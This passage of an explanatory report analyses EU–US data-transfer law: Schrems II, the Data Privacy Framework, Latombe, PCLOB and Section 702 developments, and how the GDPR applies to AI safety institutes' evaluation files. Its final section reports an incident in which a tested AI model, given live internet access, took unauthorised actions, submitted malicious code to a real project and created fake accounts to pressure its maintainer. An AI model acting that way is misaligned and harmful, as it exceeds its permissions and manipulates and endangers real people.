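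The other power, Executive Order 12333, let the NSA tap cables on the floor of the Atlantic and collect data before it reached the United States and became subject to the surveillance statute. According to the High Court, no statute governed these activities, no judge oversaw them and nobody could challenge them in court.

For non-Americans, the main limit on both powers was Presidential Policy Directive 28, which President Obama issued in January 2014. It required the agencies to keep their work "as tailored as feasible", but allowed them to collect in bulk where they could not use an identifier to focus on a specific target.

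### Why Privacy Shield failed

The Court first had to establish that EU law applied. The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the GDPR does not cover certain state activities. One could argue that, for the same reason, the regulation does not cover data that ends up with a foreign intelligence service.

In paragraphs 80 to 89, the Court rejects the argument that possible access for security purposes takes a transfer outside the GDPR. The treaty rule protects only member states, so it has no bearing on American agencies. The GDPR's exceptions concern the activities of states, and here one Facebook company was sending data to another. That transfer is itself processing carried out in the EU. Article 45 of the GDPR also expressly requires the Commission to examine a foreign country's security laws, which would make little sense if security access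 put the transfer outside the regulation. The Court limited its answer to commercial transfers between companies and did not address transfers between government bodies.

The Court also held, in paragraph 171, that a public authority interferes with people's rights as soon as it receives their data, regardless of whether the data is sensitive, whether anyone has been harmed or what the authority later does with it. Schrems therefore didn't have to prove that the NSA had read his messages. The regulator had originally rejected his complaint partly because he couldn't prove this.

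An interference can still be lawful if it is limited to what is strictly necessary. Under paragraphs 175 and 176, this depends largely on what the legislation says, so a government that acts with restraint but is not legally required to does not meet the standard. The law that permits the interference must itself define its limits. It must contain clear and precise rules, state when and on what conditions the authorities may act, and give people minimum safeguards against abuse.

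The Court concluded that Section 702 did not meet this standard. By the Commission's own description, the special court checked whether a surveillance programme aimed to gather foreign intelligence, but not whether the agencies had targeted the right people. In paragraph 180, the judges found that Section 702 indicated no limits on the power to run such programmes and no guarantees for the foreigners they might target.

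The Commission had relied on the presidential directive, which did contain some limits. But when asked by the Court, the US government accepted that the directive gave individuals no rights they could enforce against the authorities in court. Executive Order 12333 gave them none either. The order also permitted bulk collection of data in transit without judicial review, and the Court found that the scope of that collection was not defined clearly enough (paragraph 183). It concluded that the agencies' access went beyond what was strictly necessary.

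In Schrems II, the court found American surveillance programmes disproportionate because the rules governing them were too loose. It said in paragraph 178 that it did not first need to decide whether they destroyed the essence of the right to private life, a finding that would have brought the surveillance under the general rule stated in Schrems I. Proportionality suited the facts better, since PRISM worked from selectors and was hard to describe as access to everything. The US government could also respond to this ruling by tightening its rules without abandoning the programmes.

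The Court didn't consider how much useful intelligence Section 702 surveillance produced, or whether the NSA could have managed with fewer selectors. The judgment therefore contains little of the analysis expected by readers who think a strict necessity test should weigh a power's benefits against its harms. The judges would probably reply that they can't weigh these until the law defines the power's limits.

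Privacy Shield might have survived some vagueness in the rules if Europeans had been able to challenge what the agencies did. The Commission's decision acknowledged that they often could not, because some of the legal bases for surveillance, including Executive Order 12333, came with no means of redress. Where Europeans could sue in principle, American judges would still dismiss the case unless the claimant could show standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake. The High Court added that the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, the most important basis for challenging unlawful surveillance, did not protect EU citizens.

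To fill the gap, the United States had created an Ombudsperson to whom Europeans could complain. The Court compared this office with the principle that people must be able to go before an independent and impartial court to see, correct or erase their data. The Ombudsperson was a senior State Department official who reported to the Secretary of State. The Secretary appointed the Ombudsperson and, as far as the decision showed, could dismiss them without any special obstacle.

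The court also found that nothing in the Privacy Shield decision gave the Ombudsperson power to issue binding orders to the intelligence services (paragraph 196). The US government had promised that the services would correct any violation the Ombudsperson found, but this was a political promise that a complainant could not enforce.

In paragraph 197 the Court referred to a "body" that offers guarantees equivalent to those of the Charter, a term that could include something other than an ordinary court. The current EU–US arrangement relies on a body that is not an ordinary court.

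Privacy Shield ended on the day of the judgment. The Court decided in paragraph 202 that no transition period was needed, because the exceptions in Article 49 of the GDPR were still available. This is one of the less convincing parts of the judgment, since thousands of companies were sending data every day. Most of them had to use the standard contractual clauses instead.

### Contracts that cannot bind a government

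The Court upheld the standard clauses even though, as it acknowledged in paragraph 125, they can't restrain the NSA, which doesn't sign them. Privacy Shield was an adequacy decision, in which the Commission had wrongly asserted that American law gave enough protection. The Commission made no assertion about any country's law when it approved the clauses, which are the same for every country.

For the Court, their validity depended on whether they would stop a transfer that had become unsafe. It decided in paragraphs 137 to 149 that they would, because of the duties they impose:

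- The exporter and the recipient must check the destination country's law before any transfer. If no extra safeguard can make up for its defects, the exporter must stop sending.
- A recipient that can no longer comply must tell the exporter. Criminal law may forbid it to reveal a particular request from the authorities, but it must still report that it cannot honour the contract.
- The recipient must then return or destroy the data it already holds.
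- If the exporter carries on regardless, the national regulator must suspend or prohibit the transfer.

Transfers under contractual clauses require the same level of protection as transfers under an adequacy decision. As the European Data Protection Board's *Recommendations 02/2020 on the European Essential Guarantees for surveillance measures* (2020) points out, the reasons for annulling Privacy Shield therefore also matter to anyone who relies on a contract. An exporter that switched from Privacy Shield to the clauses still had to consider Section 702.

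This placed a heavy burden on exporters, because every company with a foreign supplier now had to assess foreign surveillance laws for itself. The Commission had got US surveillance law wrong twice, even with its own lawyers and direct access to American officials. The Court said that extra safeguards might be needed but did not say which ones would work against Section 702. Encryption can help if the recipient only stores the data and the exporter keeps the key. It helps little if the recipient has to read the data to do its job, since a company that can read the data can also be ordered to hand it over.

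### The four guarantees

European regulators drew the four guarantees on state access, known as the European Essential Guarantees, from the case law after Schrems I, and the Board updated them in November 2020. Regulators, exporters and the Commission can use them to assess any country's surveillance laws. The paragraph numbers in the table refer to Schrems II.

| Guarantee | What it requires | What the Court found in American law in 2020 |
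|---|---|---|
| A. Clear, precise and accessible rules | Public and binding law that defines its own limits and that people can rely on in court | Section 702 set no limits that protected foreigners, and the presidential directive gave them no enforceable rights (paragraphs 180–182) |
| B. Necessity and proportionality | Access that stays within what is strictly necessary for a sufficiently important aim | Neither power was confined in this way, and the bounds of bulk collection were unclear (paragraphs 183–184) |
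| C. Independent oversight | Supervision by a judge or another independent body with real powers | The special court did not review individual targets, and no judge reviewed collection in transit (paragraphs 179 and 183) |
| D. Effective remedies | An independent body that individuals can turn to and that can bind the intelligence services | Some surveillance was beyond any legal challenge, and the Ombudsperson was neither independent enough nor able to give orders (paragraphs 191–197) |

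Much of the detail comes from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which enforces a separate treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, and is not an EU body. Under its case law, surveillance legislation should at least define the categories of people whom the state may watch, limit how long it may watch them, and set out how officials examine, use and store the material and what precautions they take when they pass it on. People should be able to find out in what circumstances the state may intercept their calls, but they do not have to be able to predict when it will, since that would defeat the purpose of the surveillance.

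The Strasbourg court prefers judges to oversee surveillance but accepts other bodies that are sufficiently independent of the government and can see secret files. It did not accept oversight by an interior minister who was directly involved in commissioning the surveillance.

Remedies are harder, because people rarely know that the state has watched them. A government can notify them once doing so no longer endangers an investigation, or let anyone who suspects surveillance bring a case without having to prove it. The Board also raises the problem that intelligence agencies sharing material across borders often forbid the recipient to disclose it to third parties. The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner believes that ban should not apply to oversight bodies, because they cannot provide a remedy without seeing the evidence.

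A country that fails the guarantees cannot be essentially equivalent. Because they cover only state surveillance, a country can still fall short after meeting them, for example if its rules for companies are weak. The Board wants assessors to judge the guarantees together rather than one by one, since strong oversight is worth less if the rules are vague. Two competent lawyers could disagree about whether the same country meets them.

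### Are EU states held to the same standard?

The main objection to Schrems II is that the EU demands more of the United States than of its own members. European intelligence services also intercept communications, and the treaties leave national security to each member state. The Court refused to apply that treaty rule in the United States' favor, while nine governments, including those of France, Sweden and the United Kingdom, were citing the same rule in another case to argue that EU privacy law did not apply to their own surveillance measures.

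The Irish High Court asked whether it should compare American law with EU law or with the laws of the member states and, if the latter, whether the actual practices of their security services counted. In paragraphs 97 to 101 of Schrems II, the Court of Justice chose the GDPR read in the light of the Charter, because it does not interpret EU law by reference to national law. That choice makes sense because national surveillance laws differ, and comparing American law with them might well make the weakest the standard for everyone. But it does not show that member states themselves meet the EU standard, or even that they have to.

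The Court said more about government surveillance on 6 October 2020, less than three months after *Schrems II*, when it ruled on French, Belgian and British laws. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) announced that EU law prohibits general and indiscriminate retention or transmission of traffic and location data, even for national security, with an exception for serious threats. Traffic and location data are the records of who communicated with whom, when and from where.

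In *La Quadrature du Net and Others*, the French and Belgian cases, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the nine governments' argument, holding in paragraph 99 that a measure does not escape EU law merely because its purpose is to protect national security. When a state orders telecom companies to keep data or hand it over, the companies do the processing, and EU law regulates them. The Court then applied the standard it had applied to the United States. Paragraph 132 requires clear and precise rules, minimum safeguards and interference limited to what is strictly necessary, in much the same words as paragraph 176 of Schrems II.

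The British case, *Privacy International*, is the closest parallel to Section 702. British law could require telecom companies to pass traffic and location data to the intelligence agencies in bulk. The EU court held that this went beyond what was strictly necessary because it affected everyone who used electronic communications, as the Strasbourg court later summarised in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. So the charge of a double standard is mostly wrong where a government obtains data by giving orders to companies.

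*The Future of Data Retention Regimes and National Security in the EU*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, also notes that indiscriminate retention remains possible in some circumstances, which softens the rule a little. Under paragraphs 137 to 139 of *La Quadrature du Net*, a member state may order telecom companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. The order must have a time limit, which the state can renew, and a court or independent authority with binding powers must be able to review it. A government that sees itself as permanently under threat could use this exception often. Still, the Court found conditions of this kind missing in American law, so the exception alone does not show that it treats member states more leniently.

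The objection is stronger when a state collects the data itself. According to paragraph 103, if a member state intercepts communications directly, without imposing obligations on telecom companies, the EU's electronic privacy rules do not apply. Apart from a directive on police data, only national law applies, including the national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention still constrains the state, but in some respects less strictly than the Charter does. It requires a remedy before a national authority, which need not be a court, whereas the Charter requires a tribunal. The European Data Protection Board does not address this difference when it writes that the standards behind its guarantees are binding on member states.

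The consequences of a breach also differ between the US and EU member states. After Schrems II, American companies lost Privacy Shield immediately. If a member state kept an unlawful surveillance law, data from other member states would still flow there freely, because the GDPR treats the EU as a single area. Opponents would have to challenge the law in court, probably for years.

An American official could fairly point out that US tapping of Atlantic cables helped to bring down Privacy Shield, while a European service that taps a cable itself answers mainly to its own country's law and to the European Court of Human Rights. This difference doesn't make the judgment on Privacy Shield wrong, because Schrems has the same rights under the Charter even if a European agency may also be violating someone's rights.

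## Does the current EU–US data agreement pass the Schrems II test?

After the Court of Justice annulled Privacy Shield, the European Commission and the US government negotiated a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework (DPF). American companies still certify themselves much as they did before. Nash (2025) points out in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe* that the important changes are in the rules for the intelligence agencies. The EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, accepted those changes in September 2025. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on them, and several of the American institutions the Commission relied on have since changed or stopped working normally.

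### The executive order and the Review Court

The new limits are in *Executive Order 14086*, which President Biden signed on 7 October 2022. An agency may collect communications only after determining that this is necessary for an intelligence priority the government has validated, and only in a way that is proportionate to that priority. It must prefer targeted collection, and may collect in bulk only if it cannot reasonably get the information by targeting, and only for listed purposes such as countering terrorism, espionage and cyberattacks. The President may add purposes to the list, and may keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security.

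"Necessary" and "proportionate" are terms from EU law, and they are stricter than "as tailored as feasible", the wording in President Obama's 2014 directive. But American officials apply them, and the body that hears complaints must follow US Supreme Court case law, so the terms may come to mean something different in the US than in the EU.

That body is the Data Protection Review Court, which the Attorney General created by regulation to replace Privacy Shield's Ombudsperson. Suppose the Paris research company stores its participants' records with an American cloud provider certified under the DPF, and one participant suspects that the NSA has obtained hers. Her complaint would go through four steps:

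1. She complains to the French data protection authority. She describes the data she believes went to the United States, how it got there, which agencies she suspects (if she knows), what law they may have broken and what remedy she wants. She does not have to prove that anyone spied on her.
2. The French authority forwards the complaint to the Civil Liberties Protection Officer, who works for the US Director of National Intelligence. The officer decides whether an agency broke American law and can order it to put things right.
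3. Either she or the agency can ask the Review Court to look at the case again. Three judges re-examine it in full, with a special advocate whose job includes presenting her interests. They can ask for more information and replace the officer's decision with their own, which is final and binds the agencies.
4. She receives a standard reply, to the effect that the review either found no violation or led to an order for a remedy. It does not tell her which, or whether the agencies ever had her data.

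The fourth step would frustrate most complainants, but it protects secrecy. The second and third steps still give them a decision that the intelligence services must obey, which the Ombudsperson could not provide.

The judges are also better protected than the Ombudsperson was. There are at least six, and they serve renewable four-year terms. They must not have worked in the executive branch in the two years before their appointment, and at least half should have been judges. The Attorney General appoints them but can dismiss them only for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity. The Commission considered all this sufficient and adopted its adequacy decision on 10 July 2023.

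### What the General Court decided in *Latombe*

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU General Court to annul the decision. The court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025 in *Arrêt du Tribunal* (2025), usually called *Latombe*. It left open whether he was entitled to sue, because his case failed anyway. At the hearing, he had dropped an argument about language rules, which left four grounds.

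**An independent tribunal established by law.** Latombe argued that the Review Court was part of the executive. The Civil Liberties Protection Officer works for the head of the intelligence services, but the General Court thought this did not matter because the Review Court can overturn the officer's decisions. Latombe also objected that the Attorney General consults the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), itself an executive agency, before appointing judges. The General Court replied that the board was designed to be independent, with five members serving six-year terms and no more than three from one party. Finally, Latombe objected that the regulation bars the Attorney General only from "day-to-day" supervision of the judges. The General Court pointed to other rules that forbid interference with the judges and limit their dismissal.

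The Charter also requires a tribunal "previously established by law", and Congress never passed a law creating this one. The General Court held in paragraphs 71 and 72 that the guarantees of independence in the founding text matter more than whether the text is formally a statute. This is the part of the judgment most open to attack. The court had explained a few paragraphs earlier that the requirement exists to stop the executive from organising courts at its own discretion, yet the American executive created the Review Court and could abolish it. However, Schrems II left room for a body other than an ordinary court.

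Latombe argued that an independent authority should have to approve bulk collection beforehand. According to Lewis Silkin's *Transatlantic trouble* (2025), the General Court found in paragraph 105 that Schrems II requires, at a minimum, judicial review afterwards, which the Review Court provides. That is a fair reading, since the Court of Justice had objected to the absence of any review. But the Review Court acts only on complaints, and people rarely know when an agency has copied their data in bulk. Latombe also cited the *La Quadrature du Net* rulings and the Strasbourg court's *Big Brother Watch*, in which the judges wanted an independent body to authorise bulk interception from the start. The General Court distinguished these cases, and Nash thinks it arguably read their principles quite narrowly to do so. It also rejected Latombe's complaint about the President's power to update the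 list of purposes in secret.

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain important decisions made entirely by software, and American law has no general equivalent. The court replied that the GDPR often still applies to the company concerned, and that American laws, such as those on credit, housing and employment, cover most other cases. It considered the remaining gap too small to make the whole system inadequate.

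**Security.** The last ground was that the decision did not ensure secure processing of the data. It failed too.

The General Court judged all of this on the facts and law of July 2023, an approach it called settled case law for challenges to EU acts (paragraph 22). The legal blog EU Law Analysis (2025) objects that the Court of Justice has previously assessed adequacy decisions as things stood when it heard the case. *Schrems I* does allow judges to consider later events. Nash attributes the difference to the type of case. Latombe sued directly for annulment. On Nash's account, a complaint that reaches the Court of Justice through a national court, as both of Schrems's did, could let it examine how the American system has worked since July 2023. If that is right, *Latombe* establishes little about whether American protection is adequate now. The General Court pointed to the Commission's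 duty to keep monitoring American law as the way to address later changes.

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The notice of appeal, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), lists four grounds:

- The General Court was wrong to find that the rules for appointing and dismissing the judges leave their independence intact.
- It was wrong to hold that the Review Court could be "established by law" without an examination of the formal status of its founding text.
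- It misread Schrems II, and wrongly set aside the other European rulings, when it accepted bulk collection without prior approval.
- It contradicted itself, and made an error of law, in accepting the President's power to update the purposes of bulk collection secretly.

He did not renew the arguments about automated decisions and security, so the appeal concentrates on state surveillance. It was still pending in November 2026.

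### An oversight board without a quorum

Under the American system, PCLOB is also supposed to check every year whether the Civil Liberties Protection Officer and the Review Court handled their cases on time and saw all the necessary information, and whether the agencies obeyed them. The board is then supposed to certify the result publicly. Since complainants learn almost nothing about their own cases, outsiders depend on this check more than on any other.

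Early in his second term, President Trump fired the board's three Democratic members. In November 2025, Nash wrote that the board had no quorum and so probably could not open new investigations. It could still publish staff work, such as PCLOB's *Review of Policies and Procedures Implementing Enhanced Safeguards* (2025), which examined the procedures that agencies had adopted under the order and came with a statement from one member, Beth Williams. But reviewing written procedures does not show what happened to complaints.

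Two of the fired members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that the removals were unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit (2025), the appeals court in Washington, suspended that ruling in July. Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (2025), in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, record that the appeals judges then paused the case to await a Supreme Court decision about another agency. The case was still undecided on 13 November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court to protect the board. LeBlanc told Just Security that European confidence in the DPF had relied substantially on PCLOB's independent reporting.

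In September 2025, months after the firings, the General Court described PCLOB's membership as bipartisan. Its rule on timing required it to consider the board as it stood in 2023.

### Section 702 lapses

Section 702, the surveillance law that the Court of Justice had criticised in Schrems II, expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress did not renew it in time. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that surveillance can still continue, because orders already in force remain valid until they expire. The special surveillance court reportedly approved a year of collection in March 2026. The court can still compel internet companies to cooperate and hold them in contempt if they refuse.

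According to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), collection can therefore run until 17 March 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees have joined the effort to renew the law before the new Congress takes office, possibly by attaching it to the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates want major reforms first. As of 4 December, Congress had still not restored Section 702 (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). The disputed warrant would apply to searches for Americans' communications, so Europeans would gain nothing from it.

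A permanent lapse of Section 702 might bring American law closer to the European standard. The Court of Justice had complained that no judge reviewed individual targets under that section. Without it, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

But the agencies might obtain some of the same intelligence in other ways. On 6 June, the Republican chairs of two Senate committees asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence community draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Surveillance under such an order could proceed without the special court's approval, which would be harder to reconcile with Schrems II than Section 702 was. When the General Court rejected Latombe's claim about indiscriminate surveillance, it relied on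 the fact that the surveillance statute authorised only targeted collection. Europeans would be worse off if the surveillance continued without the statute's limits.

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the reactions to it

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. President Trump had removed one commissioner, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, without cause. The majority overruled a 1935 precedent and held that the FTC exercises executive power, so Congress cannot protect the commissioners from dismissal by the President.

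The 2023 decision described the FTC, which enforces companies' promises under the DPF, as the kind of independent supervisory authority that the GDPR calls for. *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*, by Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, notes that the Commission supported this description by stating that the President could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That statement is no longer true. This problem is separate from the Schrems II test, which concerns the state's own access to data, but an arrangement that passes the test can still be inadequate if nobody independent supervises the companies.

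noyb, the privacy organisation that Schrems founded, reacted the same day. In noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, Schrems called on the Commission to withdraw the adequacy decision in an orderly way. noyb counted 259 references to the FTC in the decision and argued that EU treaty law makes independent oversight compulsory.

The European Data Protection Board was more cautious. Its chair, Anu Talus, wrote to the responsible commissioner on 31 July, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The Board asked the Commission to "closely assess" whether the ruling affected the DPF and to keep it informed, but did not ask for suspension.

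By November, both governments said that the DPF still stood. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reported on a privacy conference where Alex Greenstein, who runs the DPF at the US Department of Commerce, said he saw no practical effect. The FTC could still enforce companies' promises, and few complaints reached it because companies, outside dispute services and arbitrators dealt with them first. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission described an "ongoing assessment" and said that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the DPF.

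The European objection is that a President can now fire FTC commissioners who use their powers against a company he favours. Greenstein's answer addresses only the powers themselves, which nobody had disputed. The officials also had a strong reason to reassure their audience, since more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the DPF by then. Schrems had said in August that his lawyers were drafting a new challenge, but he had not filed it by the conference.

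### Does the ruling reach the Review Court?

If *Slaughter* also let the President dismiss the Review Court's judges at will, the DPF would have much the same defect as Privacy Shield. noyb comes close to that position, describing the Review Court as an executive body within the Justice Department that is independent only because of an order by President Biden, which President Trump can change at any moment. It says the Supreme Court has now adopted the theory that the President must control all executive bodies.

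Christakis, Propp and Swire, in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*, give three reasons why the ruling stops short of the Review Court:

- The Supreme Court restricted what Congress may impose on a President. The limits on dismissing the Review Court's judges come from the executive itself, and older cases hold that the executive must obey its own regulations while they remain in force. In *United States v. Nixon*, the Supreme Court applied this rule to a regulation that gave the Watergate special prosecutor his authority.
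- The majority expressly left open whether Congress may protect adjudicators outside the ordinary federal courts, such as the judges of the Tax Court.
- The Review Court's judges look like "inferior officers", whom a department head appoints to do a limited job. The majority did not overrule the cases that allow such officers protection from dismissal.

Christakis and colleagues have the better argument on the narrow question of what *Slaughter* decided. They advocated this kind of design in 2022, when many privacy groups wanted an act of Congress, and a statute protecting the judges might have been more exposed to the ruling than the regulation is. The firings at PCLOB don't settle the matter either, because the lawsuit over them is about whether Congress restricted removal at all, while the Attorney General's regulation expressly restricts it.

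Their argument does not refute noyb's other point, that the executive is bound only "while" the rules remain in force. That point would hold even if *Slaughter* had been decided the other way. Christakis and colleagues reply that the Attorney General cannot simply ignore the regulation and would have to repeal it through a public, reasoned procedure. But a President can revoke an executive order with a signature, and Nash recalls that President Trump revoked more than 80 on the first day of his second term. He has had a practical reason to keep this one, since revoking it would threaten a data flow on which many American companies depend, but a future President might weigh that political incentive differently.

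The DPF therefore comes much closer to passing the Schrems II test than Privacy Shield did. It has stricter written limits and a review body that can give binding orders. Its weakest points are bulk collection without prior independent approval and a tribunal that the executive can abolish, both of which are before the Court of Justice in *Latombe*. Dvoretzky and colleagues see at least a reasonable possibility that the Court will annul the decision. If the Court did so because of American surveillance or the remedies against it, transfers under standard contractual clauses would be in doubt too.

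### How long the findings last

| Arrangement | Commission's finding | End | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 26 July 2000 | Annulled 6 October 2015 | 15 years and 2 months |
| Privacy Shield | 12 July 2016 | Annulled 16 July 2020 | 4 years |
| Data Privacy Framework | 10 July 2023 | Still in force on 5 December 2026 | Nearly 3 years and 5 months so far |

The DPF will outlast Privacy Shield if it survives until mid-July 2027. How long an arrangement lasts is a poor guide to its quality. Safe Harbor had the weakest safeguards and lasted longest, mainly because Schrems did not complain until 2013.

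The Commission has never itself withdrawn an adequacy finding for the United States, and Dvoretzky and colleagues doubt that it will withdraw this one. They argue that the Commission has repeatedly found US data protection adequate, despite objections from regulators and the Court, because it wants data to flow.

Any finding of equivalence is vulnerable because it depends on another state's institutions, which that state can change on its own. A President dismissed most of the oversight board, PCLOB, a surveillance statute reached its expiry date, and a court ruling removed the FTC's protection. None of these events altered the adequacy decision, which stays in force until someone withdraws or annuls it. The delay has some value, because thousands of organisations could not reorganise their data transfers every time US institutions changed. But the sender bears the risk in the meantime, and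 PCLOB's case shows that this can last more than a year. That may be tolerable for a customer list, but an institute that had sent abroad the details of an unpatched software flaw would want to know within days that the recipient's oversight had broken down.

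## How much evaluation data does the GDPR cover?

The GDPR's transfer rules, including adequacy decisions and the Schrems II test, apply only to information about people. The GDPR does not restrict the export of details of an unpatched software flaw, for example, because they are not personal data. How much the transfer rules matter to safety institutes depends on how many people appear in an evaluation file and whether any recipient could identify them.

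### Personal data and pseudonymised data

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. A natural person is a human being rather than a company, so a developer's training methods are not personal data. A person is identifiable if someone could single them out by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. In a study with 40 participants, the description "the former naval officer with a chemistry doctorate" is probably enough to identify someone, even without a name.

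The Court of Justice reads "relating to" broadly. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about a professional exam, it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were personal data of both the candidate and the examiner, because they expressed the examiner's opinion. By the same reasoning, an expert's remark in a human uplift study that a participant's attack plan would never work relates to both the expert and the participant, and even a tester's written opinion of a model relates to the tester.

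Data is pseudonymised when its holder has replaced names and similar details with codes and keeps the key separately and under protection. For example, an institute might send a partner the record of "participant 17" but keep the list that shows who participant 17 is. Data is anonymous when nobody can be identified from it by any means reasonably likely to be used, and the GDPR does not apply to it. It is harder to determine whether the GDPR applies when a recipient has the coded records but not the key.

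### The ruling in *EDPS v SRB*

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on such a case on 4 September 2025 and explained the ruling in *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, handled the collapse of Banco Popular in 2017. It later asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation, and sent 1,104 of their comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment carried a code that only the SRB could match to a person.

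Some of the commenters complained that the SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions, agreed with them. The EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision, but the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and sent the case back.

The full judgment, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, rejects the Supervisor's view that pseudonymised data is always personal data for everyone. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key. Under paragraph 77, they might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could not undo the coding while handling the comments, and if the coding actually prevented it from identifying the authors in other ways, such as by comparing the comments with other information. Under paragraph 82, a means of identification does not count if the risk of identification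 is insignificant in reality, for example because the law forbids that means or it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour.

The SRB lost on the privacy notice, however. When an organisation collects personal data, it must tell the people concerned who will receive it. The SRB knew who those people were when it collected their data, so it didn't matter whether Deloitte could identify them later. A safety institute that may want to share participants' records abroad should therefore say so before the study starts, even if it plans to remove the names.

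The European Data Protection Board had warned the Court that organisations could use this approach to send coded data to third countries without restrictions. The Court replied in paragraph 85 that the data becomes personal again if the recipient passes it to someone who may reasonably be able to identify the people in it. The data then counts as personal both for the onward transfer and for everything the new recipient does with it.

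This is a serious problem for exchanges between governments. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published in July 2026, list foreign intelligence agencies among those who might identify people. These agencies have computing power, experts and large amounts of other data, and the laws that restrict domestic agencies may not bind them. The Board also advises against treating a contractual ban like a legal one, because the parties can change or ignore a contract. If a foreign institute is reasonably likely to pass participant 17's record to its intelligence service, and that service may be able to identify the participant, removing the name has not made the record anonymous. Masked data can therefore still raise the question that decided Schrems II, which is what the recipient's government can do with the data.

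The Court did not decide whether the GDPR's transfer rules apply when data is personal for the sender but not for the recipient. The EDPB states that a sender who can still identify people must meet all its GDPR obligations for that data. A cautious institute would therefore use a legal transfer route even for coded records, unless it had destroyed the key and nobody could reasonably identify the participants in another way.

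### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would have added two limits to the definition of personal data. Information would not have been personal for an organisation merely because somebody else could identify the person, and it would not have become personal because a later recipient could. The first limit is close to *EDPS v SRB*, but the second would have removed much of the protection that the Court attached to onward transfers.

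In February 2026 the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, which they said would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. The member states agreed, and their draft of 3 September left the general definition alone, according to Tar (2026) in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*. Tar adds that the draft treated pseudonymised data as not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council's negotiating position of 21 October also keeps the definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation.

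The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position. Marina Kaljurand, one of the members leading its work, opposes changing the definition, as Tar reported in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (2026). The Omnibus has therefore changed nothing so far, and institutes should not expect it to take their coded files out of the GDPR.

### Sorting the example file

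Most of the six-part file from the Zero Energy example contains little or no personal data.

| Part of the file | Personal data? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scores and costs | No | Results from a human study so small that readers can recognise individuals |
| 2. Tasks with solutions | Mostly no | Authors' names, or tasks built from real emails or accounts |
| 3. Full agent transcripts | Sometimes | Whatever the agent read, remembered or broke into |
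| 4. Undisclosed software vulnerabilities | Mostly no | Names of the people who found a flaw or have to fix it |
| 5. Data on testers and study participants | Yes | Reduction to group results that reveal nobody |
| 6. The developer's confidential information | Mostly no | Names of employees, or samples of customers' conversations |

The Zero Energy transcripts probably contain few real people, since UK AISI invented the company that the models attacked. Other tests involve much more personal data. A developer might supply real users' conversations so that an institute can check whether the misuse filters work. Deleting the users' names would not remove all the personal data, because people also write to chatbots about their colleagues, patients and former partners. The Board's chair, Talus (2026), made the same point about plans to make Alphabet share search data with its competitors: anonymising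 the person who typed a query leaves the GDPR fully applicable to anyone else the data identifies.

A model can also reproduce personal details from its training data, such as a private phone number, and an institute that tests for this will record any details the model produces. Under the EDPB's draft guidance, the institute must then treat the whole dataset as containing personal data, unless it handles the personal and anonymous parts separately. One phone number could bring a collection of 10,000 transcripts within the GDPR, so it makes sense to keep transcripts containing personal data in a separate file from the start.

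### A real person in the logs

The hardest cases are transcripts of agents that act outside the test. In July 2026, UK AISI tested the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the model's safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model access to the live internet, where it took a series of unauthorised actions. UK AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

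Any name or username of the maintainer in the transcripts is personal data. So are the maintainer's messages and the model's reasoning about how to influence the maintainer. This is true even if everything the maintainer wrote was on a public website.

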